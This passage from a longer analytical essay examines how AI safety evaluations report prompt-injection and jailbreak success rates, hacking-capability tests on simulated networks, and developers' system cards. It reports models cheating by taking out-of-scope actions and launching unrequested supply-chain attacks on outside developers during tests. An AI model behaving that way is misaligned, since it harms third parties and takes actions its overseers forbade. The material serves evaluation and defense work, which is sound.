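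The published figures don't include the share of requests that at least one attack broke, but the counts limit its range. For Opus 4.8, it must lie between 8.5%, if the other attacks broke only requests that the search also broke, and 16.8%, if no two successes were on the same request. This share, which would matter to a determined attacker, may be eight times the pooled 2.0%.

Empty responses also affect comparisons between the three models. Fable 5 returned an empty response to 44% of the attempts in the search and persuasion tests, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that drew an answer, the search succeeded at nearly the same rate against both, about 10%. Franco concludes that most of Fable 5's advantage against this attack comes from declining to reply. Even if so, the original rates are the better measure of protection, because an empty response gives an attacker nothing.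 The filtered rates, which exclude empty responses, would matter if Anthropic changed the model to answer more often.

Fable 5.1 looks worse than its predecessor, especially under persuasion, but Franco used a newer attacker model against it. Kurakin and colleagues found that a stronger attacker alone could raise the success rate against one model from 0% to 13%, so the size of this decline is uncertain. The ranking also depends on how many of the five judge votes are needed to count an attack as successful. Over the two attacks that all three models faced, Opus 4.8 has the highest attack success rate if one vote is enough, while Fable 5.1 has the highest if four are required. Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule.

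The absolute rates could be too high or too low. The judges saw only responses that a first scoring program had flagged, so any successes it missed were not counted, and nobody has checked the judges' verdicts by hand on a large scale. Franco also tested without the filters and monitoring that surround a commercial product, which would probably lower the rates.

### Six thousand failed e-mails

Public attack competitions sometimes end without a successful attack. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to e-mail an AI assistant and try to make it leak a secret. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with standing instructions never to reveal credentials or run commands because an e-mail asked it to. All of the about 6,000 attempts failed, according to *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026).

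If the e-mails were independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be 0.05%. But each person sent three e-mails on average, and one person's e-mails probably resemble each other. Counting people instead of e-mails raises the bound to 0.15%. Either figure is well below the 0.5% for Opus 4.5 in the Gray Swan competition, a rate at which 6,000 attempts would be expected to produce 30 successes. Luck cannot explain the gap, but other differences between the two tests could. The model was newer, its instructions warned it about this attack, there was only one secret to steal, and the entrants worked through e-mail instead of watching the whole conversation.

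The bound applies only to further e-mails from similar people, and the challenge did not include an assistant known to be weak, which would have helped show how skilled they were. In the Gray Swan competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro in effect filled that role. Entrants broke it in all 37 scenarios, which makes their failure to break Opus 4.5 in 24 of them much more informative.

Willison takes the result as a sign that training models against injection is working. He still advises against deploying a system in which one successful injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through.

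### Who the attackers are

All these rates depend on the attackers' skill, which nobody has measured. Suppose 90% of the attempts on a model come from beginners, who succeed 0.1% of the time, and 10% come from experts, who succeed 4.1% of the time. The overall rate is 0.5%. If beginners make twice as many attempts next time and experts make the same number, the rate falls to about 0.3% although the model hasn't changed. The fall from 3.4% in Gray Swan's earlier competition to 3.2% in the later one is therefore no evidence of progress, and the two competitions also used different models and tasks.

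The attempts are also not independent. The 50 most active entrants accounted for about 88% of the activity in the later competition, and one person supplied all 63 versions of a template that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. With an average of 586 attempts per person, a correlation of only 0.01 between attempts by the same person would reduce 272,000 attempts to the equivalent of about 40,000 independent ones under Kaur's correction. That is still plenty to distinguish a rate of 0.5% from one of 8.5%, but it may not be enough to distinguish Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 1.0%, from Claude Haiku 4.5, at 1.3%.

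Attackers also reuse successful attacks and may learn them from one another. For several models, successes began to accumulate faster around the time somebody found an effective template. Dziemian points out that successes showed no sign of levelling off, and infers that more effort always produced more of them. But the total includes repeated successes with the same idea, so it would keep rising even if nobody found anything new. A count of newly broken scenarios would be better evidence.

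Prizes influence how competitors spend their effort. Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming* page for the earlier competition advertised new targets and more prize money every week, which encourages people to move on instead of spending a month on one hard case. A challenge run by Huntr, another platform, ranks winning prompts by shortness, so it rewards brevity over reliability. The prizes in the later Gray Swan competition average less than five dollars per successful attack, so a criminal who expects to steal far more than that has reason to try for longer than a competitor would.

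Competitions can also exaggerate the danger to a real product. Gray Swan asked providers to turn off their filters and by default ran the models without reasoning. In a small follow-up with one model, Kimi K2, successful attacks transferred 35% of the time without reasoning and 30% with it. Later events may be closer to actual use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Gray Swan repeated the injection competition several times in 2026 and has started a three-week challenge, with large prizes, against agents in their production software. Reflection, the AI developer that published the report, is co-sponsoring the new challenge.

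## Tests of dangerous capabilities and unrequested harmful actions

In a test of a dangerous capability, such as taking over a company's network, testers openly ask the model to do the task, usually with safeguards switched off. The model's best run is the worst case for safety, because success shows that it has the dangerous capability. Reporting the mean or a single run is normal when measuring product quality, but in a threat assessment it can make a model look less dangerous than it is.

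### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Let $p$ be the probability that one run completes a task, and suppose that runs are independent. The probability that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds is called pass@k, and the probability that all $k$ succeed is called pass^k:

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k,\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k=p^k.$$

The first formula is the one behind ASR@N. With $p=0.3$ and $k=10$, pass@k is 97.2%, while pass^k is 0.0006%, or about one in 170,000.

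A product usually needs a high pass^k, since a company that has an agent make ten payments wants all ten to be right. A threat assessment usually needs pass@k, because an attacker can discard nine failed runs and use the tenth. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026), a study of coding agents, reports both, following earlier advice.

Pass@k can still overstate a threat because it doesn't account for the consequences of failed attempts. A failed attack on a well-monitored network, for example, may alert the defenders and spoil later attempts. The attacker also has to know which attempt succeeded. That is easy with a stolen file, but someone with ten laboratory protocols, only one of which works, may need months to identify it. If a criminal attacks many companies once each, the mean success rate is the right figure. At 30%, a thousand attacks would produce about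 300 victims.

### Ten runs against a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, the first model to do so. The same ten runs allow several summaries:

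| Summary | Result | What a reader would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Best run | 32 of 32 steps | The model can take over this network unaided |
| Share of runs completed | 30% | Most attempts fail, but failure is far from certain |
| Mean progress | 22 of 32 steps | The model typically gets about two thirds of the way |
| All ten runs completed | No | The model is not reliable |
| One run chosen at random | 70% chance of "not completed" | Probably that the model can't do it |

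The mean progress is the most misleading of these. Three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Someone who saw only the means, 22 and 16, would think the new model got somewhat further, and would not learn that it had finished three runs. AISI avoided this by publishing the number of completed runs and a chart of the range between the worst and best runs.

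The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The apparent size of Mythos Preview's improvement depends on the summary statistic. Its mean success rate doubled, from 30% to 60%. If we draw three of the ten runs at random, the chance that at least one succeeded rose by a factor of 1.4, from 71% to 97%, and the chance that all three succeeded rose by a factor of 20, from 0.8% to 17%.

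Ten runs are also too few to measure the improvement well. If both versions had the same 45% chance of finishing, ten runs of each would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The improvement is probably real, because the newer version also completed a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before. The figures for GPT-5.5 vary too. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* cites two completions in ten from the institute's first report on that model, but the May post gives three.

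Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found a similar limit in ordinary programming work. The best of three attempts at a task was reliably better than a single attempt. But when they compared two agents on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time, and telling them apart would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. A few runs may therefore show that a model can do something dangerous without being enough to show which of two models is more dangerous.

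The choice of summary matters less when a model succeeds nearly every time. AISI's hardest simulated network, "Zero Energy", has stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in, and AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished and that an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

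Twelve successes in twelve attempts are strong evidence of a threat but much weaker evidence of reliability. They are compatible, at the 95% level, with a true success rate as low as 78%. At that rate, at least one success in ten attempts is practically certain, but ten out of ten would happen only 8% of the time.

The Zero Energy test overstates the models' abilities in some respects and understates them in others. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists conditions that made the attack easier: nobody was defending the network, one of the usual Windows protections was off, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But AISI thinks that bigger budgets, better software around the model or human guidance could all improve the results. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so an attacker could easily afford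 several.

### Elicitation and lower bounds

A model's score depends partly on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out what the model can do by giving it suitable tools, clear instructions, and enough computation and attempts. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that a success proves the model can do the task, while a failure may only mean that the testers did not find the right approach, so a capability test gives a lower bound on the model's abilities.

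One example is a test of whether OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo could exploit a common type of software flaw. In the original benchmark, it exploited 5% of the flaws. When another team, Project Naptime, gave the same model better tools and a better way of working, it exploited 71% with one attempt per flaw and 100% with several. The tools and way of working therefore accounted for most of the original underestimate, and the number of attempts accounted for the rest. Running the original benchmark many more times might not have revealed the underestimate.

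Weak elicitation matters most when a developer argues that a model is safe to release because it cannot do something dangerous. If a hundred attempts all fail, the statistical upper bound on the success rate allows for bad luck but not for poor tools. A developer with a bad set-up could therefore honestly report a low upper bound and still be wrong about what an attacker would achieve.

The computation budget can have the same effect. AISI limits each attempt at its shorter hacking tasks to 2.5 million tokens. Six of these tasks would take an expert more than eight hours, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt under this limit. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth on every attempt. In the simulated networks, AISI allowed 100 million tokens and expects that more would improve the results. It keeps the low limit on the shorter tasks to compare new models with old ones, and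 says the limit understates what models can do. The limit is reasonable for following a trend, but the capped results are not a sound basis for claiming that a model is unable to do something.

A lower bound can go out of date quickly. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck in the office part of the network. The newer version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. A company that had relied on the April result would have been protected only until the next version, although the later result does not show that the April version could have completed the test.

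Different testers may also reach different lower bounds for the same model. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security-testing company Irregular reported no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". AISI later reported that the same model had taken over AISI's hardened network in every completed run. The two results don't strictly conflict, since the targets differed and the configuration mistake helped the model in AISI's test. But someone who read only Irregular's result could easily have drawn too strong a conclusion from it.

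Barnett and Thiergart go further and argue that current tests cannot establish an upper bound on a model's capabilities, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation was good enough. They allow an exception in principle for misuse by people, where testers only need to find everything that attackers could get the model to do. If testers can retrain the model for the task or use a version that never refuses, and attackers cannot, then the testers' failure to elicit a capability is meaningful evidence that attackers would fail too. This advantage mostly disappears once somebody publishes or steals the weights. It also offers little reassurance about a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no tester had elicited.

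### Scoring choices and time horizons

Some evaluators summarise a model's ability as a *time horizon*, the length of task it completes with a stated probability. They measure length by how long a human expert would take. AISI uses a probability of 80%, and estimated a 16-minute horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its hacking tasks. METR, a research non-profit, usually reports the 50% horizon for software tasks.

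In June 2026, METR published time horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol of 11.3 hours, 71 hours, or more than 270 hours, depending on a single scoring choice. METR did not describe any of these estimates as robust.

Horizons are this sensitive because success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer. Suppose a model completes 60% of eight-hour tasks, and each doubling of task length lowers its success rate by ten percentage points. Its 50% horizon is then 16 hours. If another scoring rule raises the 60% to 80%, the horizon quadruples to 64 hours. If the test contains no tasks longer than eight hours, both horizons are extrapolations. AISI also has few long tasks, with only six of eight hours or more and none longer than 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so AISI could not tell from them where its ability ends.

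Evaluators often face such a scoring choice when a run breaks the rules. In METR's evaluation of OpenAI's o3, the model exploited the scoring in seven of 164 attempts on one set of tasks. According to Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, counting these as successes would have put its score well above that of human experts. In their own main experiment, agents broke the rules about which data they could use in ten of 312 runs, including the seven with the highest scores. Excluding those ten runs lowered the best score from 0.829 to 0.770, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but barely changed the differences between the agents' averages. The best score is the right one to report in a threat assessment, but cheating distorts it more than any other summary of the runs.

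Whether a tester should count such a run depends on what the model did. If it found an answer file that exists only in the test, the run is not evidence of how well it could attack real networks. If it reached its goal by breaking into a machine that the instructions had ruled out, it showed an ability that a criminal could use. In AISI's hacking evaluations, every model tested tried at least sometimes to cheat, which AISI defines as taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach the goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of tests.

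The 50% success rate in the definition also assumes one attempt. An attacker with four independent attempts has a 50% chance of success on tasks that the model completes in 16% of single attempts, so this attacker's 50% horizon is longer than the published one.

### Harm that nobody requested

Breaking the rules of a test is also a safety problem in itself, because the model has done something harmful that nobody asked for. In July 2026, models that AISI was testing took such actions against real people and organisations on the open internet. The institute then built a simulation to measure how often models do this.

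Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, gave models a hard hacking exercise with a list of permitted targets. Earlier attempts had failed, and the internet appeared to be open by accident. A supply-chain attack puts harmful code into software that the target relies on, which here meant attacking outside developers unconnected to the exercise. Other language models simulated the internet, so nobody was harmed. The researchers ran each of 100 scenarios five times, with OpenAI's classifiers for blocking such activity turned off.

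GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver harmful code to an outside project in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5, which faced fewer scenarios, never tried. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes these attempts as completed attacks, but the count also includes attempts that the simulated developer blocked.

Nobody selects the best run here, so the rate scales differently than in a capability test. If each run has a probability $r$ of an unrequested attack, $n$ runs produce $nr$ attacks on average, and the chance of at least one follows the pass@k formula. The last row of the table uses an invented rate.

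| Rate per run | Expected attacks in 10 runs | At least one in 10 | Expected attacks in 1,000 runs | At least one in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29.2% | 2.9 | 97% | 292 | almost 100% |
| 6.3% | 0.6 | 48% | 63 | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 1% | 1 | 63% |

If agents attacked in 0.1% of runs, a test of 500 runs would probably record no attacks, and the result would look excellent. A company that runs 100,000 agents a day on similar tasks would still expect about 100 attacks a day. That average holds even if the runs are not independent, but the attacks may then come in clusters. Agents that share messages could all copy one bad idea, which may have happened when some 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Clustering would make days without attacks more likely, but the worst days would have many more attacks.

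The 29.2% rate does not estimate how common this behaviour is in ordinary use, because Souly and colleagues designed the scenarios to bring it out, and OpenAI's classifiers would probably have blocked much of it. Within the test, however, the rate is a lower bound, because some runs ended while the model was still struggling to set up a false identity.

GPT-6 Astra attacked much less often when the testers added a sentence to its instructions stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. On the ten scenarios that had most often led to out-of-scope behaviour in early testing, it attacked in 26 of 50 runs without the sentence and four of 49 with it. At the lower rate, the chance of at least one attack in ten runs is still 57%.

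The replies the model received also affected the results. In the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs, and always got an automated message telling it to proceed using its best judgement. It treated this message as permission in 44% of runs. Such messages are standard in tests of agents, and the setup resembles real use when an agent works overnight with nobody watching. The test probably overstates the risk in settings where a person would reply and refuse.

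Asking a model what it would do is a poor substitute for watching it act. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July incident in a simulation that began when Mythos 5 was about to attack an outside developer. They edited the model's notes to include as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the developer was a real person unconnected with the test. With about four of these, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every run they observed. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack reduced this to three runs in 25.

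Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said the attack would harm real people. A safety test that only asked direct questions would have recorded mostly reassuring answers. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Souly and colleagues suspect this raised GPT-6 Astra's rate, while Järviniemi and colleagues suspect it lowered Claude Opus 5.5's.

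## What developers report about their own models

Companies usually publish safety test results in a system card or model card when they release a model. Outsiders can rarely attack a model before its release, so at first the card may be the only safety evidence a customer has. The company chooses the attackers, the number of attempts they get and the settings, and it has a commercial interest in the result.

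### One rate or several

Some companies describe their tests in more detail than others. Anthropic's February 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 gives separate prompt injection results for four kinds of agent and for several limits on the number of attempts. Anthropic's July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 does much the same and adds a comparison with other companies' models.

In its table of malicious-use tests, xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) gives only one rate per test for each version of the model. OpenAI also gives single rates for some tests. In a post about preparing GPT-6 Astra for release, it reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI gives average rates per attempt for prompt injection against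 the three GPT-5.6 models.

| Published result | Attacks | Attempts | Configurations | Margin of error beside the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6, tool use | Fixed | 1, 10 and 100 | Reasoning on and off | No |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6, coding and computer use | Adaptive | 1 and 200 per scenario | Reasoning on and off, safeguards on and off | No |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6, browser | Adaptive | 10 per scenario | Reasoning on and off without safeguards, off with them | No |
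| Anthropic, Opus 5, comparison with rivals | Fixed | 1, 10 and 15 | Reasoning on, Claude without safeguards | No |
| Anthropic, Opus 5, coding and computer use | Adaptive | 200 per scenario | Reasoning on and off, safeguards on and off | No |
| Anthropic, Opus 5, browser | By professional red-teamers | 10 per scenario | Reasoning on and off, no safeguards or the strongest | No |
| Anthropic, Opus 5, harmful requests | Fixed list of requests | One rate | With and without the consumer system prompt, no other safeguards | Yes |
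| GPT-5.6, indirect injection, from TechRepublic | OpenAI's own tests | Average per attempt | One rate per model | No |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, cyber jailbreaks | OpenAI's own tests | One refusal rate | One rate per model | No |
| xAI, Grok 4.20, hijacking | AgentDojo | One rate | One version of the model | No |

A single refusal rate is weak evidence of how a model would handle a persistent attacker. GPT-6 Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the requests. With ten attempts at each request, an attacker would get at least one response that wasn't a refusal for between 8.5% and 59% of them, depending on how evenly the failures were spread. The rate could also overstate the danger, because a response that isn't a refusal may still be useless, and OpenAI adds classifiers and offline monitoring to the model's own refusals. In the Astra system card, OpenAI describes the model as significantly more robust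 to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer trajectories. Astra's refusal rate of 91.5%, compared with 59% for Sol, supports this for one set of tests, but it doesn't show how the two models compare after many attempts.

xAI's table rounds violation rates to two decimal places, so a reported 0.00 could be any rate below 0.5%, or one success in 200 attempts. With jailbreaks in the user's message, the rate was 0.01 or 0.02, depending on the version. Cisco's single-prompt rates for the older Grok 4.1 Fast were 24% and 34%. The newer model may be much safer, but Cisco also used its own attacks and no content filters, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.

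The table includes an unflattering result for xAI. Attackers hijacked Grok 4.20 in 33% of the tests in AgentDojo, a benchmark also used in xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). If xAI used AgentDojo's standard attack, a determined attacker would probably succeed more often, since Nasr and colleagues raised the success rate against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro from 30% to 100% by adapting the attack.

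Google spreads its results over several documents. Google DeepMind publishes full evaluation results in separate safety reports and summarises them in its model cards. *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) announced a white paper on the security of Gemini 2.5. The study of agent swarms by Kurakin and colleagues, also from Google DeepMind, includes successful attacks on the company's newest model, Gemini 4 Argon. Someone who compared only model cards could therefore underestimate how much Google discloses.

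### Claude Opus 4.6 in code and on a screen

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 with Shade, an adaptive attack tool from Gray Swan. In one test the agent wrote code, and in the other it operated a computer through its graphical interface. The table shows the results with extended thinking, Anthropic's reasoning mode. The last column is ASR@200, counted by scenario.

| Model and test | One attempt | 200 attempts |
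|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, coding, no safeguards | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use, safeguards on | 9.7% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.5, computer use, no safeguards | 28.0% | 78.6% |

VentureBeat described the coding result as a 0% success rate across 200 attempts, but the attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario, not 200 in total. The coding percentages for the older models are all consistent with 40 scenarios, the number Anthropic gives for the same kind of test in July, which would make about 8,000 attempts. If these were independent, the 95% upper bound on the success rate per attempt would be about 0.04%. But attempts at the same scenario are related, so for estimating the share of other coding scenarios an attacker could break, there are only 40 trials and the upper bound is about 7%.

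The computer-use percentages are consistent with 14 scenarios, again the number in the July card, so 78.6% would be 11 scenarios and 57.1% would be eight. If the scenarios were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the 78.6% would be 49% to 95%. The safeguards nearly halved the success rate per attempt but protected only three more scenarios, so they would help more against an attacker who gets one attempt than against one who gets 200.

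The improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 also depends on the number of attempts. The newer model's rate is about ten percentage points lower at one attempt, but the two models are tied at 200 attempts, with or without extended thinking.

The Opus 4.5 results also show how much a 0% attack success rate depends on the attacker. With extended thinking, the model had resisted every computer-use attack by an earlier version of Shade, and VentureBeat credited it with "complete resistance". Anthropic then worked with Gray Swan on a stronger attacker because the old test could no longer measure improvement. The stronger attacker succeeded against the same model in 78.6% of the scenarios. This result is a good reason not to treat the 0% for coding as evidence that Opus 4.6 is immune.

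Later coding results are consistent with this caution. In its July card, Anthropic reports that the Shade attacker broke Opus 4.8 in 23 of 40 coding scenarios with thinking and in 38 without it. Opus 4.8 may be easier to break than Opus 4.6, or the attacker may have improved. Readers can't tell which because the July table doesn't include Opus 4.6.

The 78.6% attack success rate after 200 attempts may be too high for a computer-use agent in deployment. Anthropic points out that the attacker was optimised against Claude, that the agent could always find the planted instructions, and that the scenarios were simplified. A real attacker would also seldom get 200 tries at the same task. But an attacker who plants one text on a popular page can reach many agents, and the 17.8% success rate for a single attempt is already high for that kind of attack.

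### Changes in grading and safeguards

A published rate can also fall without any change in the model. In November 2025, attacks on Opus 4.5 in Gray Swan's tool-use benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. In February, Anthropic reported 16.5% for the same model with a hundred attempts. It had corrected grading errors in the benchmark and no longer reported direct attacks, in which the user is the attacker. These changes probably account for most of the difference. If grading errors caused much of it, the original 63% made the model look less safe than it was.

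On the corrected benchmark, attackers given a hundred attempts succeeded against Opus 4.6 more often with extended thinking (21.7%) than without it (14.8%). The benchmark has only 19 scenarios, so the difference amounts to little more than one of them. Anthropic presents this result as a departure from earlier Claude models, for which reasoning had increased robustness. But its own computer-use results show a much larger increase for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose one-attempt rate rose from 19.0% to 41.8% with reasoning. In coding, reasoning lowered that model's rate from 31.6% to 18.3%. The effect of reasoning on injection attacks evidently varies even for a single model, so a developer who publishes results for only one mode could make a model look better or worse than it is.

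Anthropic's February card also makes a claim that is true but rests on a favourable comparison. It says that Opus 4.6 with new safeguards outperformed Opus 4.5 with the previous ones in a browser test with 389 scenarios. The percentages correspond to three broken scenarios for Opus 4.6 and four for Opus 4.5. With the previous safeguards, however, attackers broke Opus 4.6 in only one scenario. None of these differences is large enough to rule out chance, and the new safeguards have the advantage of raising about one fifteenth as many false alarms. Anthropic published all the figures, so readers can make the other comparison themselves.

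### Claude Opus 5 against other companies' models

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on a new benchmark of 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, built with Gray Swan, government institutes and other developers. The attacks came from a public competition that followed the one described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), whose co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. The rates below are Anthropic's own figures.

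| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Meta's Muse Spark | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 43.9% |

Anthropic stresses that one attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often than fifteen against Opus 5. The success rate against Sol was about 15 times the rate against Opus 5 at one attempt and 10 times at fifteen, although rounding makes the first ratio imprecise. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, the one-attempt rates would lead to success within fifteen attempts about 3% of the time against Opus 5 and 38% against Sol. Both observed rates were lower, so the successes were probably concentrated in some of the scenarios.

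The figures have no margins of error, but we can roughly judge which differences could be due to chance. If each attack ran once and counted equally, 0.2% would be about two successes, 0.5% about six, and 3.1% about 35. Chance could easily explain the difference between two successes against one Claude model and six against another, but it could hardly explain the difference between two and 35. Successes in the same scenario are related, though, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than these counts suggest.

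The selection of attacks is a bigger problem for the comparison than chance. Anthropic kept attacks that transferred well between the competition's target models. This filters out attacks that exploit a weakness specific to one model, which are the ones an attacker who practised on Opus 5 would look for. The benchmark therefore measures resistance to attacks already known to be widely effective. That is useful, but it may be a poor guide to which model would hold out longer against an attack written for it.

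Anthropic marks the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as not directly comparable, because competition entrants had attacked that model and may have developed some of the attacks on it. It also warns, citing Nasr and colleagues, that static benchmarks can give "a false sense of security". It then reports adaptive tests, but only of Claude models, so the only comparison with rivals is the static one.

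Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards but reached other companies' models through their public endpoints, which may have had some. This probably makes the comparison less favourable to Claude, because any hidden safeguards would lower the other models' rates. The effect of reasoning settings is harder to assess. All the models used extended thinking, but companies implement it differently, so the settings may not have been equivalent.

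Anthropic also reduced the number of attempts in this type of test, from up to a hundred in its February report to up to fifteen in July. It says that Claude models had been close to the best possible score on the old benchmark and that the new one distinguishes models better at low attempt counts. The supply of attacks also limits the number of attempts, since 1,130 attacks over 28 scenarios is about 40 each. Still, even the highest rates in the new chart are for a much less persistent attacker than in February. If the attacker kept drawing from a similar supply of attacks, the success rate at a hundred attempts would be between 2% and about 13% for Opus 5, and between 20% and about 77% for Sol. The lower limits apply if all further attempts fail, and the upper limits apply if all scenarios are equally hard.

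### Two rankings of the same models

OpenAI's own injection tests rank its three GPT-5.6 models in the opposite order from Anthropic's chart. TechRepublic reports that indirect attacks in OpenAI's tests succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. In Anthropic's chart, Luna is by far the easiest of the three to break and Sol the hardest.

The use of fifteen attempts probably doesn't explain this reversal, although a ranking can reverse as the number of attempts grows. Under the formula for independent attempts, a model that fails 2.94% of single attempts has at most a 36% chance of failing within fifteen, but Anthropic measured 43.9% for Luna. Luna's single-attempt failure rate in Anthropic's test must therefore have been at least 3.8%, which is higher than Sol's 3.1%, so the order was probably reversed from the first attempt.

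The attacks are a more likely cause, since each company used its own test set. OpenAI's figures also come from an August update, after Anthropic's test, and the models may have changed in between. For Sol, the two companies' single-attempt rates are close, at 3.77% and 3.1%. But a buyer choosing between Sol and Luna would reach opposite conclusions from the two sets of results, and neither set includes a margin of error.

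The kind of attack matters even more than who ran the test. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded against Sol in about 0.05% of direct attacks, while the indirect rate was 75 times as high. Quoting the direct rate instead of the indirect one for an agent that reads e-mail would make it look far safer.

In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI warns that results vary somewhat between runs, and that scores in older system cards are generally not directly comparable with new ones because policies, graders and data sets change. It still reports scores to three decimal places. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.959 on requests about violent crime, while the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, an earlier model, scored 0.967. Even with 1,000 independent prompts per model, this difference of 0.008 would be within the usual margin of error of about 0.017.

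### Attempts and scenarios in the same test

Anthropic reports two success rates for each setting in its adaptive tests of Opus 5, one per attempt and one per scenario. In coding environments, with thinking and without safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios (32.5%). Both figures come from the same roughly 8,000 attempts, of which about 45 succeeded. In February, Anthropic had labelled the equivalent columns "1 attempt" and "200 attempts", which makes the effect of persistence clearer. Its July discussion of the coding results quotes only the per-attempt rates and calls them low, though the same table includes the scenario counts.

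The scenario counts also give some idea of the noise. For Claude Mythos 5, attackers broke eight coding scenarios without safeguards and 11 with them. A safeguard that inspects incoming text for injections is unlikely to make the model easier to attack, so the difference is probably due to chance. If chance can move the count by three, the fact that attackers broke 13 Opus 5 scenarios with thinking and eight without it is only weak evidence that thinking makes the model easier to attack.

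In coding tests with thinking enabled, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 7.03% of attempts, more than twelve times Opus 5's rate. But the attacker had been optimised on "a previous set of models" before Anthropic transferred it to the latest ones. If that set included Opus 4.8, the attacks were tailored to it and not to Opus 5, and part of the improvement would disappear against attacks tailored to Opus 5. The computer-use results suggest that much of the improvement is real, because there the attacker was optimised directly on the test cases, and the success rate still fell from 7.14% for Opus 4.8 to 0.54% for Opus 5.

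In the browser test, Anthropic compared the unprotected model with the model in "auto mode", its strongest set of safeguards. With thinking enabled, attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 11 of 129 scenarios when it was unprotected and in none in auto mode (95% upper bound 2.3%). Anthropic says that Claude Cowork, the product in which it ran the test, always has at least the injection detectors switched on, so customers who don't use auto mode have protection somewhere between the two. Reporting both ends of the range is legitimate, but the table has no figure for the level in between, which many customers may have.

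Without a system prompt, Opus 5 responded harmlessly to 96.34% of ordinary harmful requests (±0.16 percentage points). This figure averages results with reasoning on and off, but a customer uses one or the other. The margin doesn't include the difference between the two modes.

Opus 5, tested as a coding agent, received 61 malicious requests ten times each and refused in 89% of the runs. Like the ASR@4 results in V3AST-Bench, this average doesn't show whether the model failed to refuse a few requests every time or many requests occasionally. Anthropic has the data to distinguish these cases and could report it in one more column.

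### Claims that no serious jailbreak exists

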